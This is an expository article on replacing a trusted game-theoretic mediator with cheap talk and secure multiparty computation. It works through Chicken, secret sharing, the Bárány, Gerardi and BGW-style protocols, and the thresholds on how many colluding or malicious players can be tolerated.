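# Replacing a trusted mediator with cheap talk and secure multiparty computation

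## What does a trusted mediator do, and what would it mean to replace one?

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted party that receives private messages from the players and sends each of them a private recommendation about how to act. The mediator has no stake in the outcome and cannot force players to follow its recommendations. Even so, it can help them reach outcomes that they could not reach by deciding independently, and these are often better for all of them. Since the early 1980s, game theorists and cryptographers have studied when players could get the same result without a mediator by sending messages to one another. Game theorists call these messages cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and do not directly affect the payoffs.

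Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, explain why hiring a mediator is not always practical. Three companies in a negotiation can hire an auditing firm. On the internet, though, the groups that want to collaborate keep changing, and a group may not have time to find a mediator, let alone one that all its members trust.

### A game of Chicken

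The usual example is small enough to check by hand. Chicken has two players. Each can chicken out (C) or dare (D), and they choose at the same moment. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, give the game these payoffs, with player 1's first in each pair:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

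The pair (C, C) is not stable, because a player who expects the other to chicken out gets 5 by daring and only 4 by chickening out too. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose their strategies independently, and neither can raise its own expected payoff by switching while the other stays put. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and gets 5 while the other chickens out and gets 1. In the third, each player privately tosses a fair coin to decide, and each expects only 5/2, because a quarter of the time both dare and get nothing.

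A public coin flip does better. If it lands heads, player 1 dares and player 2 chickens out, and if it lands tails, they swap roles. Each player's expected payoff is 3, and no fair mix of the Nash equilibria gives them more.

Now add a mediator who draws one of the pairs (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C), each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only that player's own half. If both obey, each expects (4 + 1 + 5)/3, or 3 1/3. Whether they will obey depends on what each can work out from the half it hears:

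- A player who hears D knows that the other heard C, since the mediator never draws (D, D). Obeying pays 5, the most that anyone can get in this game.
- A player who hears C knows that the other heard C or D, with equal probability. Obeying pays (4 + 1)/2 = 5/2 on average. Daring pays (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2 as well. It's a tie, so there is nothing to gain from disobedience.

The arrangement depends on each player seeing only its own recommendation. Suppose a player who is told C also sees the other's recommendation. If the other was told D, obeying is still best (1 against 0), but if the other was told C, the player will dare and get 5. So players who can see both recommendations won't follow (C, C). That leaves (C, D) and (D, C), which is equivalent to the public coin and worth 3. The extra third of a point depends on a player who is told C not knowing what the other will do. A player who is told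 D can work out that the other was told C, but this does no harm.

The tie depends on the particular payoffs. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses a version of Chicken in which each player gets 6 at (C, C) and 0 at (D, D). If only one player dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. The same three-way draw gives each player an expected payoff of 5, compared with 4 2/3 in the equilibrium with private randomising. A player who hears C expects 4 from obeying and 3 1/2 from daring.

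A mediator doesn't always help the players. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, point out that in the first version of the game a mediator could draw (D, D) in place of (C, C), again with probability 1/3. Obeying would still be optimal for both players, but each would expect a payoff of 2, which is less than they get from tossing private coins. In some games, a mediator has no effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so no recommendation to cooperate will persuade either player, however the mediator correlates it with the other player's recommendation.

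### Obedience and honesty

A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over joint actions such that each player, knowing only its own recommended action, wants to play it. Write $p(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the probability that the mediator recommends $a_i$ to player $i$ and $a_{-i}$ to the others, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The distribution $p$ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

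$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\, u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

The left side is what player $i$ gets by obeying when it hears $a_i$, and the right side is what it gets by playing $b_i$ instead. (Dividing both sides by the total probability of hearing $a_i$ turns them into the conditional averages of the Chicken example.) For player 1 hearing C in the first version of Chicken, the condition is $4p(C,C) + p(C,D) \ge 5p(C,C)$, which simplifies to $p(C,D) \ge p(C,C)$. For player 2 it is $p(D,C) \ge p(C,C)$. So if the mediator recommends the cooperative pair with probability above 1/3, at least one player will gain by disobeying. No correlated equilibrium of this game can therefore give both players more than 3 1/3.

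The idea goes back to Aumann (1974), *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, although no mediator explicitly appears there. Forges and Ray (2024), in a fiftieth-anniversary review with the same title, explain that the article mainly concerned players who base their choices on outside events, such as horse races and elections, and who may disagree about the probabilities of those events. Correlation with agreed probabilities was a special case. In his 1987 paper, Aumann assumed that the players share one prior probability distribution over the states of the world. He proved that if each player maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium. On this account, the mediator is a convenient way to picture any situation in which rational players have seen different but related things.

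It is enough to consider mediators who recommend actions. Whatever signals the players might observe, a mediator can instead recommend the actions those signals would have led to, and the distribution over actions will be the same. Players will still follow the recommendations, because a player who would not deviate when it knew more has no reason to deviate when it knows less. Forges and Ray also note that a mediator does not help in some games. In two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, correlation cannot improve on Nash equilibrium for both players, and one standard model of competing firms has only one correlated equilibrium, which is its Nash equilibrium.

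Unlike Chicken, many games involve private information, such as a bidder's valuation or a firm's costs. Game theorists call what a player privately knows its *type*. In these games, a mediator can ask the players to report their types before it recommends anything. A player can then misreport its type, disobey its recommendation, or do both, lying first and then using the recommendation as a clue to what the others are about to do. In a *communication equilibrium*, each player does best by being honest and obedient, given that the others are. *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) defined the concept for games that unfold over several stages, requiring that no player expect at the outset to gain by manipulating its reports or its actions. (Forges treated the concept in the same year.) Myerson also defined a stricter version, the sequential communication equilibrium, in which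 no player could ever expect to gain by manipulation, whether at the outset or later.

A player might also refuse to report, so a complete description of a mediator must include what it recommends when a report is missing. Dodis and Rabin handle this by treating silence as one more possible report.

### Three games with the same payoffs

To say what replacing the mediator means, Abraham and colleagues set three games side by side.

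- The *underlying game* is the one whose payoffs matter. Chance gives each player a type, from a distribution that everybody knows, and then all players act once, simultaneously. Payoffs depend on the types and the actions and on nothing else.
- The *game with a mediator* adds rounds of private messages. In each round the players send the mediator something (or nothing), the mediator answers each of them separately, and any player may then take its one action in the underlying game.
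- The *cheap-talk game* has no such helper. The players send messages to each other and then act.

Formally, Abraham and colleagues treat the cheap-talk game as a game with a very dull mediator, one that only forwards mail.

Game theorists usually assume that the conversation ends at a moment known to all players, who then act simultaneously. Abraham and colleagues consider this assumption too strong to be practical and drop it. In their cheap-talk game, players may talk forever, and once someone has deviated from the protocol, some may still be talking after others have acted.

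A strategy profile (one strategy for each player) in the cheap-talk game *implements* a strategy profile in the game with a mediator if, for every combination of types, both lead to the same probability distribution over joint actions. In Chicken, this means that after talking, the players choose (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C) with probability one third each, and never (D, D). The conversation and the actions that follow it must also form an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game. Without this requirement, a strategy profile could count as an implementation even if players would gain by deviating from it. When exact implementation isn't possible, *epsilon-implementation* allows a small error and requires that no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by deviating.

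This definition requires matching the distribution of actions. That is slightly stronger than the requirement in Dodis and colleagues' main theorem, which is only to match the payoffs. The definition also concerns one equilibrium at a time, so a cheap-talk game that implements the intended equilibrium may also have others, including unintended ones.

The easy half of the question is showing that a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium of the cheap-talk game. The mediator collects the players' types, simulates the entire conversation by playing every role itself, and tells each player the action that its role arrived at. If a player could gain by lying to this mediator or ignoring its advice, the same player could have gained in the real conversation by talking as though it had the false type and then acting as it pleased. This is impossible because the conversation was an equilibrium. The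 argument is even shorter for Abraham and colleagues, whose games with a mediator also let the players communicate with each other, so the players can ignore the mediator and talk.

So talk never achieves anything that a mediator couldn't. Whether talk can achieve everything that a mediator can depends, among other things, on the number of players.

Chicken shows why the mediator is hard to replace. If the two players toss their coins out loud, both of them know everything, and the best fair result is the 3 they get from a public coin. If player 1 makes the draw privately and tells player 2 only player 2's half, then player 1 knows both halves and will dare whenever the draw is (C, C). Player 2 also can't tell whether player 1 made a fair draw. The players have to make a random draw together without either of them ever seeing the whole result.

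### The cryptographers' version

Cryptographers studied much the same problem without payoffs. In *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), several parties each hold a private input and want to jointly compute a function of all the inputs. Each party should learn its own output and nothing more about the others' inputs than that output implies. In Dodis and Rabin's auction example, the inputs are the bids. The auctioneer learns the highest bid and who made it, the winner learns of the win, and the losing bids stay secret. The function may also involve a random draw that no party controls. The mediator in Chicken can therefore be treated as a function that takes no inputs, makes one random draw, and gives each player a private output.

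The definition of security compares a protocol with an *ideal model*, in which all parties send their inputs to a trusted party that computes the function and returns the outputs. A protocol is secure if, for any attacker who controls some of the parties in the real protocol, there is a corresponding attacker who controls the same parties in the ideal model and gets indistinguishable results, both in what the attacker learns and in what the honest parties receive. An attacker can therefore do only what it could have done with a trusted party. But a party can lie to a trusted party too, so no protocol can make a bidder enter its true valuation. Any honesty has to come from incentives, which the conditions for a communication equilibrium address.

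Abraham and colleagues trace the results on MPC to Yao, who covered two parties in 1982, and to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, who extended his work to larger groups in 1987. Both results depend on computational hardness, the assumption that some problems, such as factoring large integers, are too hard for any attacker with realistic computing power to solve.

Computing the mediator's function securely and then playing the game is nearly enough to replace the mediator, but cryptography and game theory make different assumptions about the participants. Cryptography divides parties into honest ones, who follow their instructions for no stated reason, and malicious ones, who may do anything, including things that hurt themselves. Game theory assumes that every party follows the protocol only as long as no other action would benefit it more.

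Dodis and Rabin think that neither cryptography nor game theory is simply the harder setting. A cryptographic protocol has to withstand senseless behaviour that no rational player would engage in, while a game theorist can't assume that a core of participants will comply out of goodness. This second difficulty mostly disappears for plain Nash equilibrium, which tests each player's strategy on the assumption that the others comply. Privacy is the goal in cryptography, but in Chicken it is only a means of keeping a player who is told to play C from daring. A cryptographic protocol can also stop when someone walks out, whereas a game has to be played to the end, so each driver in Chicken must still choose C or D.

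### Splitting a secret

Many MPC protocols rely on *secret sharing*, which splits a value into pieces so that a small group of holders learns nothing about it and a large enough group can recover it. The classic scheme, Shamir's, needs only school algebra. For example, a dealer can share the secret 4 among three holders using arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. The dealer picks a random straight line whose value at zero is the secret, such as $g(x) = 4 + 5x$, and gives holder 1 the value $g(1) = 2$, holder 2 $g(2) = 0$ and holder 3 $g(3) = 5$.

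Any two holders can reconstruct the line. Holders 1 and 2 use their shares, 2 and 0, to find the slope, which is −2, or 5 modulo 7. They then subtract the slope from $g(1)$ to get the secret, $g(0) = 2 - 5 = -3$, which is 4 modulo 7. A single share gives no information about the secret, because for each of the seven possible secrets exactly one line passes through that share. To protect a secret against larger groups, the dealer uses a random polynomial of higher degree. If the degree is $k$, any $k$ holders together learn nothing about the secret, but any $k + 1$ can recover it.

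Secret sharing can help replace a mediator because the holders can calculate with values that none of them knows. Suppose a dealer has also shared the secret 6, using the line $6 + 3x$, so that the holders have 2, 5 and 1. Each holder adds its two shares, giving 4, 5 and 6. Those are points on the line $3 + x$, whose value at zero is 3, which is 4 + 6 modulo 7. The holders have added two secrets without exchanging any messages. Multiplication is harder. The product of two lines is a parabola, which two shares no longer determine, so the holders have to exchange messages to get back to a line. With addition and multiplication they can compute any function step by step, including the one that turns a random number into a pair of recommendations. At the end they send each player only the shares of that player's own recommendation.

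The example assumes that everyone hands over true shares. Handling false ones requires additional techniques, and what these can achieve depends on how the players can communicate. A *private channel* links two players so that nobody else can read their messages or impersonate either of them. A *broadcast channel* delivers the same message to everyone, and everyone knows it does, so a cheater can't tell different players different things. A *public-key infrastructure* (PKI) is an agreed record of which cryptographic key belongs to which player. Dodis and Rabin note that with a PKI and a suitable hardness assumption, the players can run a cryptographic protocol over open lines instead of private channels.

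## How can four or more players do the mediator's work by talking?

Four players can replace a mediator without cryptography if every pair has a private channel and no two players collude. Game theorists reached this result by studying card games. Bárány and Füredi (1983), in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, asked how people who can only telephone each other could deal a hand of poker fairly. Dealing cards resembles a mediator's draw because each player should see only its own cards. Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, moved from cards to joint actions in general and proved that four or more players can do without "fortune", his name for the mediator. His result covers correlated equilibria, where players have no private information. Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, dealt with games in which they do.

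In 1988, two groups of cryptographers (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, and separately Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård) published MPC protocols that do not assume any problem is hard to compute. The protocols tolerate $t$ malicious parties among $n$ whenever $n > 3t$, and the one by Ben-Or and his co-authors has no chance of error. This work does not consider payoffs, but Abraham and colleagues point out that it proves more than Bárány and Forges did, because it also handles coalitions and malicious players. It needs no threat of punishment and no knowledge of what the players want. It was also published first, although Bárány (1987) had already circulated his result as a discussion paper.

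### Bárány's scrambled list

Suppose two helpers with nothing at stake, players 3 and 4, join the two drivers in Chicken. All four know the list of pairs that the mediator would draw from: (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C). Player 1 picks a random permutation of the list, $\varepsilon$, and tells player 3. Player 2 picks a random entry, $e$, and tells player 4. The draw is $\varepsilon(e)$, the entry to which the permutation sends $e$. Players 1 and 3 don't know the entry $e$, and players 2 and 4 don't know the permutation. If either player 1 or player 2 chooses at random, the draw is fair, whatever the other does.

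Each driver now has to learn its own half of $\varepsilon(e)$ and nothing else. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) sets out a version of the protocol stage by stage, using more permutations as disguises. Player 2, for example, knows $e$. Players 1 and 4 share a random permutation $\delta$ that player 2 doesn't know. The others send player 2 enough to work out the combined permutation $\delta\varepsilon$, but not $\delta$ or $\varepsilon$ separately. Applying it to $e$ gives player 2 the drawn pair in disguise. Players 1 and 4 then send a table listing, for each disguised pair, whether player 2's half is C or D. Two of the three entries are C, and player 2 can't tell which of them stands for (C, C).

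After the first random choices, two players send each message, so a lone liar always contradicts an honest sender. The recipient can see that somebody lied but not who. In Bárány's protocol, as Gerardi (2002) describes it in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, the recipient then stops the conversation and reports the cheating. Bárány assumes the players can check the record of past messages, and they use it to identify the culprit. In the underlying game, the others choose actions that keep the culprit's payoff as low as possible.

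Forges handled private information in two steps. In the first, a device sends the players private messages but receives none from them, and the players then talk among themselves. This is enough to reproduce any communication equilibrium. The second step replaces the device with conversation. Its messages don't depend on anyone's type, so they are a correlated draw that the players can make themselves by Bárány's method. Forges calls the mechanism universal because the same scheme of conversation works for all games with at least four players. The equilibrium strategies use only finitely many messages.

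### One draw, worked through

In the cryptographers' approach, the players calculate with shares. Shamir's lines would work for Chicken, but a simpler kind of sharing keeps the numbers small. Maurer (2003) used it to build general protocols in *Secure Multi-party Computation Made Simple*. A value is the sum of four parts, modulo 3. Part 1 goes to everyone except player 1, part 2 to everyone except player 2, and so on. Each player lacks one part, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so no player alone learns anything about the value. Any two players together have all four parts, so they can work out the value if they collude.

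The players need a random number $r$ that none of them knows. Let 0 stand for (C, C), 1 for (D, C) and 2 for (C, D). Player 1 should then hear D if $1-(r-1)^2$ equals 1, which happens only when $r$ is 1. Player 2 should hear D if $1-(r+1)^2$ equals 1, which happens only when $r$ is 2. In all other cases these expressions equal 0, meaning C. Multiplied out modulo 3, they become

$$d_1 = 2r - r^2, \qquad d_2 = r - r^2,$$

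so the players have to do only one multiplication, $r$ times $r$.

To start, each player picks a random number and splits it into four parts. The value of $r$ is the sum of the four numbers, and it is random as long as at least one player chose at random. Here is one possible run:

| | Number | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Player 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
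| **Player 3** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 4** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum, modulo 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

No player sees the whole table. Each player adds up the columns it holds, without sending any messages, and gets three of the four parts of $r$. Player 1 gets 1, 2 and 0 for parts 2, 3 and 4 but lacks part 1, so as far as it can tell, $r$ could still have any value.

A dishonest player might give two people different versions of the same part, so the holders of each part compare what they received. If they disagree, the player who dealt the part has to announce it to everyone. If the dealer was honest, one of the holders must be lying, and the announcement gives the liar no new information because that holder already knew the part. Announcements need a broadcast channel, which four players can simulate over private channels with a protocol by Bracha if at most one of them cheats.

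The players next compute $r^2$. The parts of $r$ are 1, 1, 2 and 0, and $r^2$ is the sum of all the products of one part with another or with itself. No player has all four parts, but for any two parts, some player has both. For example, players 3 and 4 can both multiply part 1 by part 2, players 1 and 2 can both multiply part 3 by part 4, and players 2, 3 and 4 can all square part 1. Everyone who can compute a product shares the result in the same way they shared their random numbers. To check that two sharings of the same product agree, the players subtract one from the other, part by part, and reveal the difference, which should be 0. They then add the products together, using one sharing of each. Suppose this gives them 2, 0, 1 and 1 as the parts of $r^2$. These add up to 4, which is 1 modulo 3, the correct value of $r^2$.

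If the difference for the product of parts 1 and 2 isn't 0, then player 3 or player 4 lied, but with only two of them there is no majority to show which one. The players therefore reveal parts 1 and 2 to everyone and do the multiplication in public. Again, the liar learns nothing new, because it already held both parts.

The last step is to give players 1 and 2 their recommendations without either seeing the other's. Working part by part, the players get 0, 2, 0 and 2 for $d_1$, and 2, 1, 1 and 2 for $d_2$. Player 1 lacks only part 1 of $d_1$, and the other three players each send it privately. The parts of $d_1$ add up to 4, or 1 modulo 3, so player 1 dares. Player 2 gets its missing part of $d_2$ in the same way, finds a total of 6, or 0 modulo 3, and chickens out.

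Player 2 would prefer player 1 to chicken out, and could try to cause this by sending a 2 instead of the correct 0. If player 1 used that 2, the total would be 6, which player 1 would read as C. But players 3 and 4 both send 0, so player 1 uses the majority value, 0.

Three players have trouble here because they would split each value into three parts, with only two players holding each part. If one holder sends player 1 a 0 and the other sends a 2, player 1 can't tell which is correct. Multiplication is even worse, because only player 3 could multiply part 1 by part 2, and nobody could check the answer. Abraham and colleagues proved that a cleverer protocol can't solve this in general, because some three-player games need a punishment for cheats that is credible, or at least effective if carried out.

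### Larger groups and other games

This kind of sharing becomes unwieldy in larger groups, because it needs one part for every possible set of colluders. With ten players, protecting against any three colluders would take 120 parts. The protocol of Ben-Or and his co-authors uses Shamir's polynomials instead, so each player holds a single number for each secret. Geffner and Halpern (2023), in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, explain how it handles false shares. To guard against $k$ cheaters, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree $k$. To recover the secret, a player looks for $2k+1$ shares that lie on one such polynomial. At most $k$ of them are false, so at least $k+1$ are true, which is enough to determine the polynomial. When $n > 3k$, there are always at least $2k+1$ honest players, so the search succeeds.

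The dealer may also hand out points that do not all lie on the same polynomial. To prevent this, the protocol uses polynomials in two variables. Each pair of players can then compare a value that both of their shares determine, without revealing the secret. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* explains this method in detail.

Geffner and Halpern use these tools to build a protocol for any game with private information. Each player secret-shares its type and a random number. If a player shares nothing, the others use a default type for that player and count its number as 0. The players then compute shares of every recommendation and send each player the shares of its own recommendation.

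The players can use the random numbers to produce any distribution with rational probabilities. If every probability is a multiple of $1/N$, they draw a number from 1 to $N$ and assign each joint action a share of the numbers equal to its probability. For irrational probabilities, Gerardi has two players simultaneously announce numbers between 0 and 1. The fractional part of the sum determines which of several equilibria with rational probabilities the group will play, and neither player can influence the odds alone. If all the payoffs in a game are rational, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of such equilibria.

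### After someone has deviated

Under Nash equilibrium, a protocol can deter a deviation with a response that the other players would not want to carry out. *Sequential equilibrium* rules this out by requiring each player's prescribed move to be optimal given what that player believes has happened. The requirement holds at every point, including points that the players reach only if someone deviates.

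In the Chicken draw, for example, suppose player 3 lies about the product of parts 1 and 2, and the players reveal both parts. Player 1 already had the other three parts of $r$, so it now knows $r$. This is harmless under the cryptographic definition of security, because player 1 is honest and player 3 learned nothing. But if $r$ is 0, player 1 knows that player 2 will hear C, so it does better by daring than by obeying its own recommendation.

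Gerardi, following Ben-Porath, identifies two problems with Bárány's protocol. First, the punishment may not be an equilibrium of the underlying game, in which case the punishers would rather do something else. (In Chicken the punishment is an equilibrium, since player 2 dares and player 1 can do no better than chicken out.) Second, a player who notices a lie may prefer to keep quiet about it. Forges used Bárány's scheme, so her result has both problems too.

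In Gerardi's solution, three players send every message and the recipient follows the majority. A single liar can't change what the recipient accepts, and nobody has to report or punish the lie. This takes five players, because with four, the three senders and the recipient would be the whole group and everyone would know every message. With five players, the draw also has to be more elaborate than Bárány's. If three players knew the permutation and three knew the entry, at least one would know both, so Gerardi builds the draw from four random choices instead of two.

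Geffner and Halpern reduced the number of players needed from five to four, with a theorem that also covers coalitions. An equilibrium is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating together. If $n > 3k$ and messages arrive in fixed rounds, cheap talk can implement every $k$-resilient sequential equilibrium of the game with a mediator. The four-player result is the case $k = 1$.

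This is hard to prove because the proof must account for what players believe once they know that something has gone wrong. Geffner and Halpern give an example that is easiest to follow with four players. Each player picks a number from 1 to 4. Everyone gets 1 if they pick at most two different numbers, and 0 otherwise. A mediator deals out the four numbers at random, one to each player. If they play these numbers, everyone gets 0, and no player can do better by changing only their own number, because the other three will still pick three different numbers. Without the mediator, a player might receive messages that don't fit together. That player may suspect that the protocol has broken down and that two of the others have ended up with the same number. If the player can guess that number, they will want to play it too.

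They give every coalition of up to $k$ players what they call *paranoid* beliefs. The coalition believes that if outsiders misbehaved, they sent false messages only to the coalition and were truthful with one another. It also believes that these false messages were random and carry no information. Under these beliefs, the outsiders will complete the protocol correctly whatever the coalition does, and the coalition has learned nothing except its own recommendations, so it has no reason to deviate.

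In Chicken, a player 1 with these beliefs who heard about the dispute between players 3 and 4 would conclude that there was no dispute. It would treat the "revealed" part 1 as a random number that the others had made up and sent only to it, and would keep obeying its recommendation. It can believe this because, without a physical broadcast channel, even announcements consist of private messages.

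In a sequential equilibrium, players' beliefs must be the limit of what they would infer if everyone occasionally made mistakes and those mistakes became ever rarer. If all mistakes were equally likely, a player who received three wrong messages might well conclude that one earlier lie had misled three honest senders. Geffner and Halpern therefore make early mistakes much rarer than late ones. With four players, a mistake in round $r$ has probability $m^{-1/8^r}$, where $m$ grows without limit. One mistake in round 1 has probability $m^{-1/8}$, while three in round 2 have probability $m^{-3/64}$. As $m$ grows, the first probability becomes negligible compared with the second. A player who receives three wrong messages therefore concludes that all three senders recently lied to it, rather than that one earlier lie among the others misled them.

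These beliefs satisfy the definition, but they are strange. A player who gets the same bad news from three people concludes that all three are lying, even though a single liar would explain everything. The theorem shows only that some consistent beliefs support the equilibrium, and real players might not hold them.

Geffner and Halpern also claim that, in every game with private information, the $k$-resilient sequential equilibria with a mediator give exactly the $k$-resilient communication equilibria. Gerardi's earlier work contains a counterexample. A mediator may deter a player from lying about its type by recommending that another player take a harmful action whenever the reported types could not occur together. But the player who receives that recommendation may know that the other must have lied. In Gerardi's example, that player would get a payoff of −1 from obeying and 1 from another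 action, so the threat fails even with a mediator. Gerardi avoids the problem by assuming that every combination of types has positive probability, and Geffner and Halpern's claim needs a similar restriction.

Laclau and colleagues also need only four players, and their players hold more ordinary beliefs. When something goes wrong, they assume that one person is responsible. The method requires a longer conversation that includes public announcements. The players run eleven versions of Bárány's protocol side by side. One is close to the original, six each keep a different pair from talking directly, and four each keep a different player silent. At the end, the players make announcements that expose any tampering with the first seven versions, and they act on the first of those that shows none. If all seven show tampering, the players report what they sent and received, which lets them work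 out who did it. They then use the version in which that player never spoke.

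## How many colluding or malicious players can be tolerated?

The four-player protocols guard against one deviator. In a larger group, several players may collude, and some may have aims that the payoffs don't capture. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern addressed both problems in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006). In later work on lower bounds, Abraham and colleagues refined the definitions and determined how many players each kind of protocol needs.

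### Coalitions and players with unknown aims

Write $\sigma$ for the strategies that the players are supposed to follow, and $\tau_K$ for the strategies that a coalition $K$ might switch to. The profile $\sigma$ is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to $k$ players has a switch for which

$$u_i(\tau_K, \sigma_{-K}) > u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } i \in K,$$

where $\sigma_{-K}$ means that everyone outside the coalition carries on as before. (These are expected payoffs given the types of the coalition's members, who may share what they know.) The profile is *strongly* k-resilient if no switch benefits even one member. With $k = 1$, both definitions reduce to Nash equilibrium.

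Chicken shows how 2-resilience differs from strong 2-resilience. Suppose player 1 dares and player 2 chickens out, and they get 5 and 1. No joint switch can give player 1 more than 5, so this equilibrium is 2-resilient. It isn't strongly 2-resilient, because player 2 would gain if both played C. The mediator's equilibrium isn't even 2-resilient, because each player expects 3 1/3 from it and both would get 4 by ignoring the mediator and playing (C, C).

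The strong version also guards against joint deviations that leave some members of the coalition worse off. Those members would normally refuse to join, but another player may control them. Abraham and colleagues mention an attacker who hijacks several machines on a network, and a player who wins others over with threats or side payments. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a less demanding concept, *coalition-proof* equilibrium. As *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) explains, a coalition's deviation counts under this concept only if it is itself coalition-proof. The agreement to play (C, C) would fail this test, because each player would then gain by daring.

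Abraham and colleagues also let the members of a coalition talk privately during the game. In one of their examples, players 3 and 4 can each guess player 1's type, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A correct guess earns 5, a wrong one loses 5, and passing earns 1. Without talk, passing is best, because a guess earns 0 on average. But if player 1 can privately tell player 3 the type, player 3 gets 5 for certain. Players 1 and 2 also gain on average, because their payoffs match either player 3's or player 4's, depending on player 2's type. Cheap talk can't preserve an equilibrium like this one, because it would give the coalition the channel it needs.

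The second kind of protection concerns harm to others. A profile is *t-immune* if no set $T$ of up to $t$ players can make anyone else worse off, whatever they do:

$$u_i(\tau_T, \sigma_{-T}) \ge u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } i \notin T \text{ and every } \tau_T.$$

Many ordinary equilibria fail this test. If player 2 in Chicken always dares, player 1's expected payoff from obeying the mediator falls from 3 1/3 to 2/3. Player 2's own expected payoff doesn't change, because a player told to play C does equally well by daring.

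An equilibrium is *(k,t)-robust* if it is t-immune and also k-resilient whatever up to $t$ further players do. For any separate groups $K$ and $T$ of these sizes, there must be no joint deviation with

$$u_i(\tau_{K \cup T}, \sigma_{-(K \cup T)}) > u_i(\tau_T, \sigma_{-T}) \quad \text{for every } i \in K.$$

The right side is what a member of $K$ gets by following $\sigma$ while the players in $T$ misbehave, and the left side is what it would get by joining them.

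Abraham and colleagues suggest thinking of the $t$ players as rational players whose payoffs nobody else knows, so they don't have to be malicious in the ordinary sense. They are counted separately from the colluders because incentives work only on players whose payoffs are known. If the others know what a colluder wants, they can threaten it with a worse outcome. A player with unknown payoffs may not mind that outcome, and may even want it.

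Such a threat is a punishment strategy. The profile $\rho$ is an *m-punishment strategy* if, for every coalition $K$ of up to $m$ players and everything it might do ($\varphi_K$), the players outside it can leave each member worse off by playing $\rho$:

$$u_i(\varphi_K, \rho_{-K}) < u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } i \in K.$$

In Chicken, daring is a 1-punishment strategy, because the other player then gets at most 1. When some players may be malicious, the others need a $(k+t)$-punishment strategy, since the colluders may have the malicious players' help.

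A punishment strategy for a t-immune equilibrium can exist only if $n > k + 2t$. Otherwise, $t$ players would be enough to carry out the punishment against all the rest, but t-immunity means that $t$ players can't hurt the rest. With $k = t = 1$, there must be at least four players.

### The thresholds

Abraham and colleagues asked when cheap talk can implement every (k,t)-robust equilibrium of a game with a mediator. The table gives their answers for players who send messages in fixed rounds and have a private channel between every pair. The last two columns give the smallest group that can tolerate one rational deviator, and the smallest that can tolerate one rational deviator plus one malicious player. The thresholds are higher when messages can be delayed.

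| Players needed | Also assumed | Implementation | Running time | $k=1$, $t=0$ | $k=1$, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n > 3k+3t$ | Nothing further | Exact, and the same protocol works for all payoffs | Has a fixed limit | 4 | 7 |
| $n > 2k+3t$ | Known payoffs and a $(k+t)$-punishment strategy | Exact | Finite on average, with no fixed limit | 3 | 6 |
| $n > 2k+2t$ | Broadcast | Small error | Does not depend on the payoffs or the error | 3 | 5 |
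| $n > k+3t$ | Cryptography | Small error | Depends on the payoffs, and on the error if there is no punishment strategy | 2 | 5 |
| $n > k+t$ | Cryptography and a PKI | Small error | As in the row above | 2 | 3 |

The first row is essentially the protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, which treats every deviator as malicious and so works for any payoffs that make the mediator's arrangement (k,t)-robust. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) gives its running time as $O(nNc)$, where $N is the number of rounds the players would have spent talking to the mediator and $c$ is the depth of the arithmetic circuit that describes the mediator's calculation. The theorem for sequential equilibria in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* has the same threshold when $t = 0$ and also holds for strong resilience.

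Counting shares helps explain the first three thresholds. With $k+t$ possible deviators, the players share secrets using polynomials of degree $k+t$. A false polynomial of this degree can pass through at most $k+t$ true shares and $k+t$ false ones, or $2k+2t$ in all. If $n > 3k+3t$, there are always more than $2k+2t$ true shares, so the players can identify the right polynomial.

With fewer players, the honest ones can still be protected by a stricter rule, which accepts a polynomial only if at least $n-t$ shares fall on it. The mediator in one of Abraham and colleagues' proofs uses this rule. If only the $t$ malicious players lie, the true polynomial still passes, so they can't disrupt the result. If all $k+t$ deviators lie, they may prevent any polynomial from passing, but they can't get a false one accepted as long as $2k+2t < n-t$, or equivalently $n > 2k+3t$. When no polynomial passes,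 the honest players know that more than $t$ players lied, so at least one liar was rational. They don't need to know which one, because they can punish everybody.

For $k = t = 1$ and six players, the rule requires five matching shares, and a false polynomial can match at most four. With five players, the rule requires only four, which a false polynomial can match. Punishment reduces the number of extra players needed per colluder from three to two, but not the number needed per malicious player, because the honest players still have to correct malicious players' lies.

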